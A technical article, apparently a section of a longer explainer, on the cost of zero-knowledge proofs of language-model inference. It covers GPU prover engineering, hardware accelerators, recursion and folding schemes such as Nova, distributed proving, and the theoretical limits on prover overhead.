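GPUs calculate with 32-bit words. A 256-bit number fills eight words, so multiplying two such numbers takes 8 × 8 = 64 word multiplications, and reducing the result modulo p takes about another 64. The prover also has to pass carries from word to word. A 31-bit number fits into one word and needs a single multiplication before the reduction. It also takes up 4 bytes instead of 32, so the GPU can fetch eight times as many numbers in the same time.

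Sumchecks lose part of this advantage because their random challenges come from the enlarged field. Sable represents each challenge by four 31-bit numbers, and multiplying two such groups takes 16 word multiplications. Solberg made multiplication in the enlarged field about 45 percent faster by adding up four products before each reduction modulo p. The sum just fits into 64 bits, because it is less than 4p², which is about 1.82 × 10¹⁹, and 2⁶⁴ is about 1.84 × 10¹⁹. The first round of a sumcheck, which handles about half of the numbers, can still use mostly ordinary 31-bit arithmetic.

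FlashProve uses a 64-bit field, whose numbers take up two words but leave more room before results wrap around.

Xia and colleagues compared large and small fields by proving the same transformer block with several versions of Expander on an ordinary processor. The versions with 254-bit numbers and elliptic-curve commitments took 13.5 and 14.2 seconds. The version with 31-bit numbers and hash-based commitments took 9.3 seconds, but its proof was about seven times larger. The test changed the field and the commitment together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. A GPU might also benefit more from these changes than the processor did.

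### Memory and waiting

Memory speed limits an operation that does little work on each number it fetches. On an A100, Xia and colleagues measured a copying speed of about 1.36 terabytes per second and a basic limit of about 9.7 trillion integer instructions per second. At those rates, the GPU can run about 7 instructions in the time it takes to move one byte, or 28 per 31-bit number. If an operation uses fewer instructions than that, the GPU's arithmetic units have to wait for data.

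Reed–Solomon encoding reached about 75 percent of the copying speed, so memory was the main limit. Simple sumcheck rounds reached 31 to 59 percent and hit the instruction limit first. Lookups reached at most 5 percent, partly because groups of threads waited for one another.

On Sable's GPU, by contrast, the largest rounds of the lookup proofs use 83 to 88 percent of the memory bandwidth, so they can hardly get faster without reading less data. This GPU has many more general-purpose cores than an A100, which probably makes memory the limit sooner. Sable's more complicated sumcheck rounds do enough arithmetic on each number that computation remains the limit.

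Short rounds are also slow because each round takes a minimum time, however little work it contains. A list of 2²⁴ numbers takes 24 rounds, and the last 12 handle at most 4,096 numbers each, too few to keep a large GPU busy. When Solberg profiled one layer of a 4,096-token proof, 4,600 short rounds took 80 milliseconds in total, while 630 long ones took 400 milliseconds.

### What better software did for Sable

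In a simple GPU prover, the GPU sends the result of each sumcheck round to the CPU, which hashes it to get the next challenge and sends that back. One layer of a 4,096-token proof has several thousand rounds, so the time spent on these exchanges adds up.

Solberg moved the hashing onto the GPU. The program that computes a round now also derives the challenge, and 16 threads each write one word of the hash function's input. This shortened the hashing step from 25.9 to 8.8 microseconds per round. The GPU could then run the main proving phase of a whole layer without waiting for the CPU.

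The CPU still had to start thousands of small GPU programs for every layer. Since nearly all layers have the same shape, Sable records the sequence of launches once and replays it with each layer's own data. The proof is byte-for-byte identical to the one produced without replay.

| Change | Layers | One text of 4,096 tokens | One text of 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden waits for the CPU | 8 | 22.0 → 20.8 s | 82.0 → 78.0 s |
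| Deriving all the main phase's challenges on the GPU | 8 | 18.1 → 16.7 s | 67.0 → 64.1 s |
| Replaying identical layers | 64 | 133 → 106 s | 503 → 497 s |
| Computing each layer's trace three times instead of five | 64 | 108.2 → 99.3 s | 479.1 → 419.3 s |

Replaying layers saved 20 percent for the short text but only 1 percent for the long one, where the GPU was already busy. Recomputing the trace less often helped at both lengths because it reduced the GPU's work.

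The finished prover has little GPU idle time left to remove. Each layer of a 4,096-token proof takes about 1.57 seconds, and the GPU is busy for 1.24 of them, so eliminating all the idle time would make the proof at most 1.27 times faster. For 16,384 tokens, the limit is 1.10 times. Solberg also compared three of Sable's main operations with those in an existing GPU library. The library was faster at some tasks and slower at others, and using it would not have made the whole prover faster.

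Larger gains from software must therefore come from doing less work, for example by committing to fewer numbers. Improvements to known sumcheck methods look small here. Solberg estimates that one improvement would save 2 to 4 percent and another about 1 percent.

Less optimized provers may have more to gain, but standard improvements don't always work. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM's code, which together cut the time to prove one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping the program running between steps saved 2.3 seconds, and no longer moving data to disk saved 1.3 seconds. The other two changes made the proof slower. The grouping method for multi-scalar multiplication added 1.3 seconds because its fixed overhead was too high for the smaller sums, and a new way of computing the trace added 2.2 seconds.

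### FPGAs and special-purpose chips

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. It suits hashing because data can flow through a long chain of small circuits. Xia and colleagues describe an FPGA design by Hirner and colleagues that makes hash-based commitments up to 264 times faster than software on a CPU, but the gain in a complete proof system was 3.85-fold. The design gets much of its speed from avoiding scattered writes to memory.

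An ASIC is a chip with circuits built for one purpose. PipeZK (2021) accelerated multi-scalar multiplication and number-theoretic transforms, but a CPU still handled other work. *SZKP* (2024) describes the first ASIC design to accelerate full proofs of this type on the chip. zkSpeed added fixed circuits for sumcheck. Its successor, *zkPHIRE* (2025), uses programmable ones because the sumcheck calculation depends on the equations being proved.

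The table gives the speedups that the designers of the main ASICs report. Xia and colleagues compiled most of these figures. The baselines and test programs differ, so the speedups can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | What it proves | Speedup over a CPU | Speedup over a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PipeZK (2021) | Groth16 | 5–10× | — |
| SZKP (2024) | Groth16 | Over 400× | 12× |
| NoCap (2024) | Hash-based proofs | 586× | — |
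| UniZK (2025) | Plonky2 | 97× | 46× |
| zkSpeed (2025) | HyperPlonk | 801× | — |
| zkPHIRE (2025) | HyperPlonk | 1,486× | — |
| PipeSC (2026) | Sumcheck only | Up to 2,756× | 5× |
| GenZA (2026) | Groth16, HyperPlonk and Plonky2 | 156–644× | 37–64× |

GenZA's results come from a simulation. Wang, Dong and Gao designed the key circuits in enough detail to calculate their area and power, then used a simulator to time whole proofs. Xia and colleagues note that the results for LegoZK, another recent design, also come from simulation instead of a manufactured chip.

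The chips' advantage looks larger against CPUs than it would against good GPU software. PipeSC's speedup falls from 2,756 times over a CPU to 5 times over a fast GPU prover. UniZK's two speedups imply that its GPU baseline was only about twice as fast as its CPU baseline, so better GPU code might close much of the gap between GPUs and UniZK. For a Groth16 test that builds a Merkle tree, Wang, Dong and Gao list times of 2,697 milliseconds for PipeZK, 301 for SZKP, 280 for a V100 GPU and 13 for GenZA. Two of the three special-purpose designs were slower than the GPU in this test, although both are very small chips.

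None of this predicts the speedup for proving a language model. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators, including FPGA and GPU designs. Only three were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional networks (a type common in image recognition). None of the 20 focuses on lookups for nonlinear functions, which take much of the time in language-model proofs.

FlashProve and Sable both ran on GPUs already on the market. Xia and colleagues also list a prover from the company Attestable, which reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. That is about 0.61 picoseconds per parameter per token, close to the rates of FlashProve and Sable.

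### Could a special chip lower the overhead?

Faster chips lower the overhead only if proving speeds up more than inference does. Suppose a new AI chip makes inference three times faster but proving only 1.5 times faster. An overhead of 90 would then rise to 180, although each proof would take less time than before.

AI chips get most of their speed from tensor cores, low-precision matrix units that provers can hardly use. To run on them, a prover has to split each 31-bit number into four 8-bit pieces, so one multiplication becomes 16 small ones, and the chip's ordinary units must then combine the results and reduce them modulo p. Tensor cores also rely on each number being used many times after it is fetched, as in a matrix product, but a sumcheck round uses each number only a few times.

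*TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got around some of this by rewriting sumchecks and encoding as matrix products. Its prover handles a circuit with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) multiplication gates in 215 milliseconds, 36 times faster than earlier GPU provers and 955 times faster than a CPU. This is the best evidence that tensor cores can help, but it doesn't mean that Sable could become 36 times faster, because Sable is already clearly much faster than those earlier GPU provers. The new prover takes about 6.4 nanoseconds per gate, while Sable, mostly without tensor cores, takes about 1.1 nanoseconds per committed number in the trace. These rates aren't directly comparable, since a gate involves several numbers.

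Google's TPUs, which are chips built for AI, have similar difficulties with large numbers. Tong, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* that the usual arithmetic for large fields used less than 1 percent of a TPU's computing power, because carries require moving individual words. They avoided carries by storing each number as its remainders modulo several small numbers. Modulo 3, 5 and 7, for example, 8 becomes (2, 3, 1) and 9 becomes (0, 4, 2). Multiplying the matching remainders gives (0, 2, 2), which represents 72. The reduction modulo p then becomes mostly a product of 8-bit matrices.

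With this method, a group of eight TPUs reached up to 10 times the throughput of a V100 for number-theoretic transforms, but only 1.2 times for multi-scalar multiplication. The V100 dates from 2017, so the comparison doesn't show an advantage over current GPUs.

An ASIC could avoid the mismatch with tensor cores, but it would still need fast memory. In GenZA's simulations, four times as many computing units made Plonky2 proofs only about 1.6 times faster. Keeping data on the chip between operations works better. Wang, Dong and Gao combined operations to do this, which reduced the memory traffic for a Plonky2 proof from 1,220 to 128 gigabytes. Another of their methods stores the short numbers in a sumcheck separately from the long random ones. It saves less when the field is small, so a prover like Sable would gain less from it than one that works with 256-bit numbers.

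Proof systems also change faster than designers can develop chips for them. Within a few years, many proof systems moved from elliptic curves to hashing and from 256-bit to 31-bit fields, so Xia and colleagues warn that a chip built for one generation of proof systems could be obsolete before it ships. Programmable designs reduce this risk but don't remove it. GenZA, for example, supports numbers of 64 to 768 bits, so a prover that uses 31-bit numbers would probably leave much of each multiplier unused.

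## How are computations too large for one proof or one machine handled?

For the largest language-model proofs, the prover works through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values when it needs them again. It never holds the whole trace in memory, so one GPU is enough. Recursion and folding can merge many proofs into one short proof, but the fastest language-model provers of 2026 don't use them. Spreading a proof over many machines produces it sooner, usually without reducing the total computation.

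### Working through the model layer by layer

For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's trace of Qwen2.5-32B contains about 600 billion committed numbers. At 4 bytes each, they take up 2.4 terabytes, 25 times the memory of Solberg's 96 GB GPU, and the error-correcting code doubles their size. A single layer's share is about 38 GB, which fits.

Solberg designed Sable to go through the model in several passes:

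1. In the commit pass, the prover runs the integer model from the first layer to the last. It builds the trace of one layer, encodes and hashes it, counts the lookups and then discards it. Apart from the commitments and the counts, it keeps only the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
2. The prover derives the random challenges for the lookups from all these commitments, so it has to finish the first pass before it can start proving.
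3. In the prove pass, the prover goes from the last layer back to the first and rebuilds each layer's trace from its stored input. The order is reversed because the sumchecks turn a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input, which is the output of the layer before.
4. In the query pass, the prover rebuilds every trace once more to open the random positions that the verifier checks.

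The stored layer inputs take about 27 GB for the 16,384-token text, roughly 1 percent of the trace. Rebuilding is quick because it only requires rerunning the integer model. For 4,096 tokens, this takes about 42 milliseconds per layer, so the two extra rebuilds add about 5 seconds to a 92.5-second proof.

The final opening needs a random combination of committed numbers from every layer, but by then the prover no longer has each layer's trace. Sable therefore combines each layer's numbers while they are still on the GPU and keeps only the much smaller result in the host machine's memory. Without this step, the prover would have to rebuild each trace five times instead of three.

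With this design, adding layers makes proving slower but doesn't increase peak GPU memory, which depends on the largest single layer. Longer texts and larger batches increase peak memory. For Qwen3-32B with 16,384 tokens, Sable could not replay recorded GPU programs because the recordings no longer fit in memory alongside the trace.

Other provers run out of memory sooner. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, and it needed 60 GB of host memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. If memory kept growing at that rate, 16,384 tokens would take about 3.4 terabytes. Sable needs 175 GiB for the same number of tokens, with a model 120 times larger. DeepProve needs more memory partly because it uses 254-bit numbers, which take up eight times as much space as Sable's.

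VeriLoRA also works layer by layer. One fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion parameters allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, yet it runs on a GPU with 80 GB. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues measured a peak of 56 GB, so the step finished on an 80 GB GPU but was too large for a 40 GB one. In the cases they measured, moving data between the GPU, the host and the disk took at most 8 percent of the proving time. Memory therefore mostly determines whether a proof can run, and matters less for how long it takes.

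### Proving that a proof was checked

Sable's passes produce one large proof. A prover can also split the computation, prove each part separately and join the proofs by recursion, in which one proof shows that another was checked correctly. Paul Valiant described the basic form in 2008 and called it incrementally verifiable computation. Suppose a computation has 1,000 steps. The proof for step 2 shows that step 2 is correct and that the verifier accepts the proof for step 1. Each later proof does the same for its own step and the proof before it. Anyone who checks the last proof has in effect checked all 1,000 steps. The prover needs memory for only one step at a time, and the proof doesn't grow with the number of steps.

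Every step must also prove the verifier's work, which can be hard even when the verifier is fast on an ordinary processor. To check a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens, the verifier runs the core of a hash function called BLAKE3 about 4.2 million times. BLAKE3 works on 32-bit words, which are too large for Sable's 31-bit field, so Solberg splits each word into four bytes. BLAKE3 also uses XOR, an operation on individual bits that Sable has to look up in a table. As a result, each run of the core needs 5,344 committed numbers.

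Solberg measured about 1.3 microseconds per run of the hash function when proving many runs together. At that rate, proving all the hashing would take about 5.5 seconds, or 6 percent of the main proof's time. For a text of 16,384 tokens, it would take 12 seconds, or 3 percent. These figures leave out the verifier's 11 to 17 million multiplications in the enlarged field, for which Solberg has not yet built a circuit. A hash function designed for proof systems would reduce the computation needed for recursion several-fold, but Sable's security would then depend on one more assumption. Each level of recursion also adds soundness error. With Sable's error of 2⁻¹⁰³, about four levels are possible before the total exceeds 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

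*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applied recursion to DeepSeek-V3, an open mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Its framework cuts the rows of each matrix into short segments and proves each segment separately. It then merges these proofs into proofs for rows, then components such as softmax, then layers, and finally the whole model. It uses a pair of elliptic curves chosen so that a proof made with one is easy to verify inside a proof made with the other.

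Wang tested eight components on an ordinary processor, with an input of 24 rows. In the table, segment time is the number of segment proofs multiplied by the average time per proof, and the rest of the total is merging time.

| Component | Segment proofs | Time for segments | Total time | Share spent on merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 768 | 1,874 s | 4,823 s | 61% |
| Normalization before attention | 1,536 | 4,101 s | 9,941 s | 59% |
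| Position encoding of the queries | 3,072 | 8,018 s | 19,275 s | 58% |
| Softmax | 3,072 | 27,556 s | 39,456 s | 30% |

With recursion, every proof was 32 to 36 KB and took about a third of a second to check, whether it covered one segment or a whole component. But for simple components, merging the proofs took longer than making them. Larger segments help because they leave fewer proofs to merge. Wang used segments of 112 numbers for one normalization and 48 for another. Each segment of either size took about 2.7 seconds, so the larger segments needed less than half as much time per number.

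The matrix product Wang tested took far longer to prove than any other component. Multiplying a 24 × 7,168 matrix by a 7,168 × 512 matrix takes 88 million multiplications, and the proof took 204,138 seconds, or 2.4 days. About 95 percent of that time went into proofs about the weights, and Wang proposes reusing those proofs for later inputs.

Reusing the proof about the weights could weaken security, though. The framework checks a product by condensing the output into a single sum, Y₀ + zY₁ + z²Y₂ + …, where z is a random number. Two different outputs can have the same sum, as (3, 1) and (13, 0) do when z is 10. This is harmless if the prover must fix the output before learning z. But the proof about the weights contains sums for one particular z, so a prover who reuses it knows z in advance and could look for a wrong output with the right sum.

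Wang's experiments prove only single components, not a complete layer. The claim that the framework can handle all 671 billion parameters rests on its design, which keeps a merged proof the same size however many proofs it combines. The tested matrix has 3.7 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the one-time proofs for the whole model would take one such computer about 1,100 years. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

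### Folding two claims into one

In recursion, the prover must prove a complete verification of the previous proof at every step. Folding avoids most of this work by merging each new claim into a running claim and proving only the final merged claim. Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla introduced the best-known folding scheme, Nova, in 2021.

Nova describes one step of a computation by the equation

Az ∘ Bz = Cz

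Here z is the list of all values in the step, the fixed matrices A, B and C describe the program, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In the simplest case, a single multiplication, the equation is a · b = c.

Two correct claims can't simply be added. From 2 · 3 = 6 and 4 · 5 = 20, adding would give 6 · 8 = 26, which is false. Nova therefore uses a relaxed equation with two extra terms, a number u and a list of errors E:

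Az ∘ Bz = u · Cz + E

An ordinary claim is the special case in which u is 1 and E is 0. Let the two claims be a₁ · b₁ = u₁c₁ + E₁ and a₂ · b₂ = u₂c₂ + E₂. Folding them takes three steps:

1. The prover commits to the values in both claims. It also computes the cross term T = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − u₁c₂ − u₂c₁ and commits to it. In the example, T = 10 + 12 − 20 − 6 = −4.
2. The verifier draws a random number r, say 2.
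3. The prover multiplies the second claim's values by r and adds them to the first's, so a = a₁ + ra₂, and likewise for b, c and u. The new error is E = E₁ + rT + r²E₂.

The table shows this fold and a second one, which adds the claim 1 · 7 = 7 with r = 3.

| Claim | a | b | c | u | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| First two folded, r = 2 | 10 | 13 | 46 | 3 | −8 |
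| Third | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| All three folded, r = 3 | 13 | 34 | 67 | 6 | 40 |

Both folded claims satisfy the relaxed equation, since 10 · 13 = 3 · 46 − 8 and 13 · 34 = 6 · 67 + 40. The running claim stays the same size no matter how many claims the prover folds into it.

Suppose the prover had falsely claimed that 4 · 5 = 21. The cross term T would be −5, and the first fold would give c = 48 and E = −10. The left side would still be 130, but the right side would be 3 · 48 − 10 = 134. A prover who knew in advance that r would be 2 could commit to T = −7 instead, which gives E = −14 and makes both sides 130. But the prover has to commit to T before it knows r, and at most two values of r would make the two sides equal for a false claim. In a field with about 2²⁵⁵ elements, the chance that r is one of those values is negligible.

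The verifier sees only commitments to the values. Nova's commitments are additive, so the verifier can combine the commitments to two lists into a commitment to the folded list. This mainly takes two multiplications of an elliptic-curve point by r. The prover includes this small calculation in the next step of the program, instead of the full proof verification that ordinary recursion requires. After the last step, the prover makes one proof that the final running claim is true.

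Later schemes remove some of Nova's limits. In Nova, the prover must compute and commit to a new cross term at every step, and each equation can contain only one multiplication. HyperNova, which Kothapalli and Setty published in 2023, allows equations with products of many values and folds them using a sumcheck, so the prover doesn't have to commit to cross terms. ProtoStar, which Bünz and Chen published the same year, turns a broad class of proof protocols into folding schemes. It also supports lookups, and the work per step doesn't depend on the size of the lookup table, which would suit functions like softmax.

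Boneh and Chen's LatticeFold (2024) bases its commitments on lattices instead of elliptic curves, and researchers expect these commitments to withstand quantum computers. They are secure only for small numbers, but folding makes numbers larger. For example, folding 2 and 4 with r = 5 gives 2 + 5 × 4 = 22. The prover must therefore split the results into small digits again, which adds work to each fold.

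### Why the fastest provers use sumcheck instead

Language models look well suited to folding. Most layers of a transformer perform the same calculation with different weights and inputs, so the same matrices A, B and C describe those layers. Training repeats the same step even more often. Kaizen, a prover for training, applies recursion across those steps.

Folding has rarely been measured on neural networks. Xia and colleagues tested ZKTorch, which folds the proofs of a model's basic operations. It took 400 seconds to prove one feed-forward block on an ordinary processor, but the proof was only 14.9 KB and took 0.07 seconds to verify, so folding works well where short proofs matter more than proving time.

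Xia and colleagues also list VFT, which folds the proofs of successive fine-tuning steps into one certificate. Its developers report that proving each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for 2,048 tokens on two to four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and that verification takes less than 0.2 seconds. These steps train only a small add-on to a fixed model.

One obstacle for large models is that Nova needs additive commitments. Hash-based commitments aren't additive, because the hash of a sum is not the sum of the hashes. Elliptic-curve commitments are additive but slow. At the 130 nanoseconds per number that *zkLLMPoT* needed, committing to Sable's trace for 4,096 tokens would take three hours, whereas Sable finishes the entire proof in 92.5 seconds. The commitment step would have to be more than 100 times faster just to match that time. Lattice-based schemes might avoid this problem, but this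 has not yet been demonstrated on a large language model.

Matrix products are another obstacle, because Nova's basic form needs a separate equation for every multiplication. Applying one of the largest matrices in Qwen2.5-32B to 4,096 tokens takes 580 billion equations. Thaler's sumcheck method avoids these equations. More general folding schemes can include methods like it, but the prover still has to commit to the rounded values and softmax outputs that take up most of the trace.

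Sumcheck provers can also benefit from repetition without folding whole layers. Sable proves parts with the same shape together in one sumcheck, then combines the remaining claims from all the layers using random weights and proves them with a single opening. Folding uses the same idea of random combination, but Sable applies it inside one proof. The verifier checks the combination at a few positions of the encoded data, so the commitments don't have to be additive. Xia and colleagues found that most open-source provers able to handle large language models use sumcheck in some form.

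### Dividing a proof among machines

The model runs before proving starts, so every layer's input is already known and different machines can prove different layers at the same time. In *NanoZK*, each layer's proof refers to commitments to that layer's input and output. The verifier checks every proof and checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Hashes link these commitments into a chain. The prover computes the hashes outside the proofs, which saves about 25,000 constraints per hash.

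Splitting the model by layer reduces peak memory by a factor equal to the number of layers. Even so, in *NanoZK*'s tests, a complete layer only 256 numbers wide needed more than the 64 GB of memory available. The proofs for a 12-layer model would total about 83 KB. Without recursion, the total proof size and the verifier's work grow with the number of layers.

*NanoZK* projects that proving GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes on one GPU and 2 minutes on 12. The client would wait one seventh as long, but the provider would pay for 24 GPU-minutes instead of 14. Nobody has measured these times. On a single processor, *NanoZK* measured only a 2.66-fold speedup from proving all the layers in parallel, because the parallel tasks competed for the same cache. Software can also limit how much of the work runs in parallel. Lim and Yong ran a modified DeepProve on a machine with 256 processor threads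 and requested 30, but the sumcheck code used only 16.

Several machines can also share one sumcheck. In the earlier example with the lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 3, 5), one machine could hold the first and third entries of each list and another the second and fourth. In the first round, the first machine computes (1 + 2X)(2 + X) = 2 + 5X + 2X² and the second computes (2 + 2X)(1 + 4X) = 2 + 10X + 8X². Adding the two gives 4 + 15X + 10X², the same polynomial as before.

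The machines exchange only a few numbers per round, but they have to wait for each other every time. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens draws about 506,000 random challenges. If each challenge required a 50-microsecond network exchange, waiting would add about 25 seconds to a proof that takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Giving each machine whole layers avoids most of these exchanges.

Lagrange, the company behind DeepProve, describes a network of machines that prove separate parts of one inference and then combine the results into one compact proof. Distributed proving made DeepProve 10.7 times faster for GPT-2, raising its speed from 174 to 1,855 tokens per minute. Gailly and colleagues report that it also reduced the memory each machine needed, which is useful because their single-machine tests used a server with 504 GB of memory.

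Whether the total cost also fell depends on the number of machines. With 16 machines of the same kind, for example, each token would take 50 percent more machine time than before. It would take less only with fewer than 11. The size of the speedup also depends on the baseline. Xia and colleagues report a peak of 174 tokens per minute on the faster of two machines. DeepProve's developers report 67 tokens per minute for 512-token texts on a 24-core server, and 1,855 would be 28 times that.

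Lagrange says that its network also lowers the cost per proof. Splitting a proof can lower the total cost if the parts run on cheaper machines with less memory, or on machines that would otherwise be idle, but it doesn't by itself remove any work.

A simpler option for a provider with many requests is to give each GPU its own requests. As with FlashProve's batches, proving several texts together reduces total GPU time but lengthens the wait. With Sable, four GPUs that each prove one 4,096-token text finish in 92.5 seconds and use 370 GPU-seconds in total, while one GPU that proves all four together takes 253 seconds.

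## How low can the overhead go in theory?

No known result rules out an overhead close to one for large language models. In theory, the prover's work need not grow faster than the computation, even for arbitrary programs, and proving a large matrix product takes far less work than computing it. The constant factor keeps the overhead high. It consists of the work the prover does for each committed number and each lookup, part of which is needed for security.

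### Provers whose work grows in proportion

A linear-time prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation. Many earlier provers had an extra factor of log S or more for a computation of S steps. For a billion steps, log S is about 30.

One source of this factor was the sumcheck for general circuits. In the GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008, the prover works through a circuit layer by layer and runs a sumcheck for each layer. Earlier provers went through every gate again in every round, so 30 rounds on a layer of a billion gates took 30 billion steps. Libra's prover (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) first goes through the gates once and adds up their contributions in a list with one entry per input value. The sumcheck then runs on this list, which halves in every round, so the rounds take about 2 billion steps in total. The prover does this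 once for the gates' left inputs and once for their right inputs. Thaler had already reached linear time for matrix products and regular circuits in 2013, and Libra extended this to general circuits.

The other source was the commitment, because Reed–Solomon encoding takes about N log N steps for N numbers. Bootle, Chiesa and Groth (2020) and Brakedown (2021) used codes that take linear time. The encoder multiplies the list by a fixed matrix of mostly zeros, so each number enters only a few additions, and the result might be a quarter as long. It encodes this shorter list the same way, then uses another sparse matrix to produce the remaining check values. The lists have N, N/4, N/16, … entries, which add up to 4N/3, so the total work is proportional to N. Brakedown's proofs are large, and Orion (2022) shortens them by using a second proof system to do part of the verifier's check.

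Sable and FlashProve use Reed–Solomon codes anyway, because the logarithmic factor matters little in practice. In Solberg's profile of Sable on a 16,384-token text, encoding the trace once takes 298 milliseconds per layer, or about 19 seconds for the whole model. The prover encodes the trace twice, so even an instant encoder would shorten the 398-second proof by only about a tenth. Linear-time codes also spread errors over fewer positions, so the verifier must open more positions to find a false value.

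### Proving as fast as computing

These provers run in linear time if each field operation counts as one step, and the field must have at least as many elements as the computation has steps. This adds overhead for programs that operate on single bits. For a circuit with a billion gates, a field element takes about 30 bits, so the AND of two bits becomes a multiplication of 30-bit numbers.

*Proving as Fast as Computing* (Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, 2021) removed this extra factor. It treats both the computation and the prover as Boolean circuits, made of simple gates such as AND and XOR, and counts their gates. For every computation with S gates, the prover has at most c · S gates, where c doesn't depend on S. The number of messages between the prover and verifier is proportional to log S, and the total communication is far smaller than the circuit for the computation.

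The main difficulty was the choice of code. Earlier provers encoded the whole computation, explicitly or implicitly, with a multiplication code, in which the entry-by-entry product of two codewords is a codeword of a related code. Reed–Solomon codes have this property because the product of two polynomials is a polynomial of higher degree. The property turns a claim about a sum of products into a claim about a single codeword. At the time, nobody knew of a multiplication code with a linear-size encoding circuit, so Ron-Zewi and Rothblum designed a sumcheck for products of codewords from a code without this property.

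The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so it is little help in estimating proving time in seconds. It also achieves only a constant soundness error, such as one in a thousand. Ten repetitions would reduce that to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but would also multiply the prover's work by ten. With a single run, it isn't safe to replace the verifier's random choices with hashes, because a cheating prover would need only about a thousand private attempts to succeed. The verifier is fast only if it first processes the whole circuit and keeps the resulting data secret from the prover. Without this preparation, its work grows with the size of the circuit.

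The result also depends on what counts as a step. Oded Goldreich, a complexity theorist, notes in his comments on the paper that standard ways of simulating one machine on another add more than a constant factor of overhead. Describing a circuit with S gates takes about S log S bits, because the description must identify each gate's inputs. A universal prover that reads the circuit would therefore exceed linear size. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum avoid this by giving each circuit its own prover, with the circuit built in. This is a small restriction for a language model, whose layers repeat the same structure.

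*Faster Sounder Succinct Arguments and IOPs* (Holmgren and Rothblum, 2022) later improved the soundness, reaching an error of 2⁻ᵏ for circuits with repeated parts, with an overhead that grows only as a power of log k. *Linear Prover IOPs in Log Star Rounds* (Athamnah, Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, 2025) reduced the number of rounds from about log S to about log* S, the number of times one has to take the logarithm of S to get down to 1, which is five when S is a billion. Fewer rounds could help on GPUs, where Sable loses time to thousands of rounds too short to keep the hardware busy.

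### The work behind each number

A constant overhead could be a factor of 5 or 5,000, so finding a practical floor requires counting operations. Sable encodes lists of up to 2²³ numbers. The transform for the longest lists has 24 stages, which comes to about 24 multiplications per committed number. Encoding turns each number into two, and each call of the hash function's core takes in 16 encoded numbers, so each committed number needs about an eighth of a call. In the profile of the 16,384-token proof, encoding takes about 30 picoseconds per number and hashing about 7.

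Inference takes even less time per number. On the same GPU, SGLang's FP8 prefill of 4,096 tokens takes 0.46 seconds, or 5.5 picoseconds for each of the 83 billion numbers in the trace. Encoding and hashing every number once would therefore give an overhead of nearly 7 against prefill, even if the rest of the proof took no time. The 16 seconds for lookups in Solberg's cost model would add another 35. Sable's actual overhead against this baseline is 200, so better engineering could reduce it, but an overhead below 10 would also require a much faster way to prove lookups.

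These floors apply to one design on one GPU. A faster hash function, a different lookup method or a chip with more integer units would lower them.

### The price of security

Lookups take so long partly because of security. If Sable drew its random challenges from its basic 31-bit field, a false claim in a sumcheck over a billion terms could pass with a probability of up to 60 / 2³¹, or about one in 36 million. A cheating prover could make that many attempts. Sable therefore draws its challenges from the enlarged field, where one multiplication takes 16 word multiplications. Most inputs to the model's matrix products have 8 bits, but once the prover mixes them with a random challenge, each result takes up 124 bits. Using inputs with fewer bits can't reduce this size, which depends on the soundness error.

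More queries, by contrast, hardly slow the prover down. With Sable's code, each of the 153 random queries has a chance of about √½, or 71 percent, of missing a sufficiently wrong commitment, so the chance that all of them miss it is about 2⁻⁷⁶. A proof of work adds another 30 bits of security. Before learning the queries, the prover must search through about a billion inputs for one whose hash has a rare form, and a cheater would have to repeat the search for every attempt.

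Adding 20 bits of security through queries alone would take about 40 more queries. The opened numbers in a 4,096-token proof would grow from 76 to about 96 MiB, but the prover would still encode and hash the same data. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) describes the same conflict between security and proof size for zkVMs. It can't just add queries, because the proofs have to be small enough to spread quickly through Ethereum's network.

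Zero knowledge may add little overhead. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs of Sable's general type, increases prover time by only about 3 percent. If that held for Sable, a 92.5-second proof would take about 3 seconds longer.

### Why neural networks can beat the general case

*Frontiers and Open Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook on proof systems, says part of the overhead of zkVMs is inherent because every operation must leave a trace that the prover commits to and checks. Matrix products don't need such a trace, because Thaler's protocol proves them without committing to the individual products and partial sums. The overhead of proving a language model therefore depends mainly on how many operations the model performs for each number the prover must commit to.

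Sable commits to about one number for every 3,200 operations. A similar design would have to commit to at least one number for each output of a weight matrix, even if it committed to none for attention, normalization or the activation function. Each layer of Qwen2.5-32B has about 73,000 such outputs per token and computes them with about 975 million operations, or about 13,000 per output. If the rest of the proving work shrank in proportion, Sable's overhead relative to FP8 inference of the prompt and reply would fall from 90 times to a little over 20 times. Reaching 10 times would also require halving the time per committed number.

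Designers have already removed some commitments. In many older lookup protocols, the prover had to commit to extra numbers after the random challenge was drawn. Papini and Haböck (2023) removed this step by proving the sum of fractions with GKR, and Sable uses their method. For long texts, the largest saving would come from proving softmax without committing to an output for every pair of tokens, or from using a model that computes fewer pairs.

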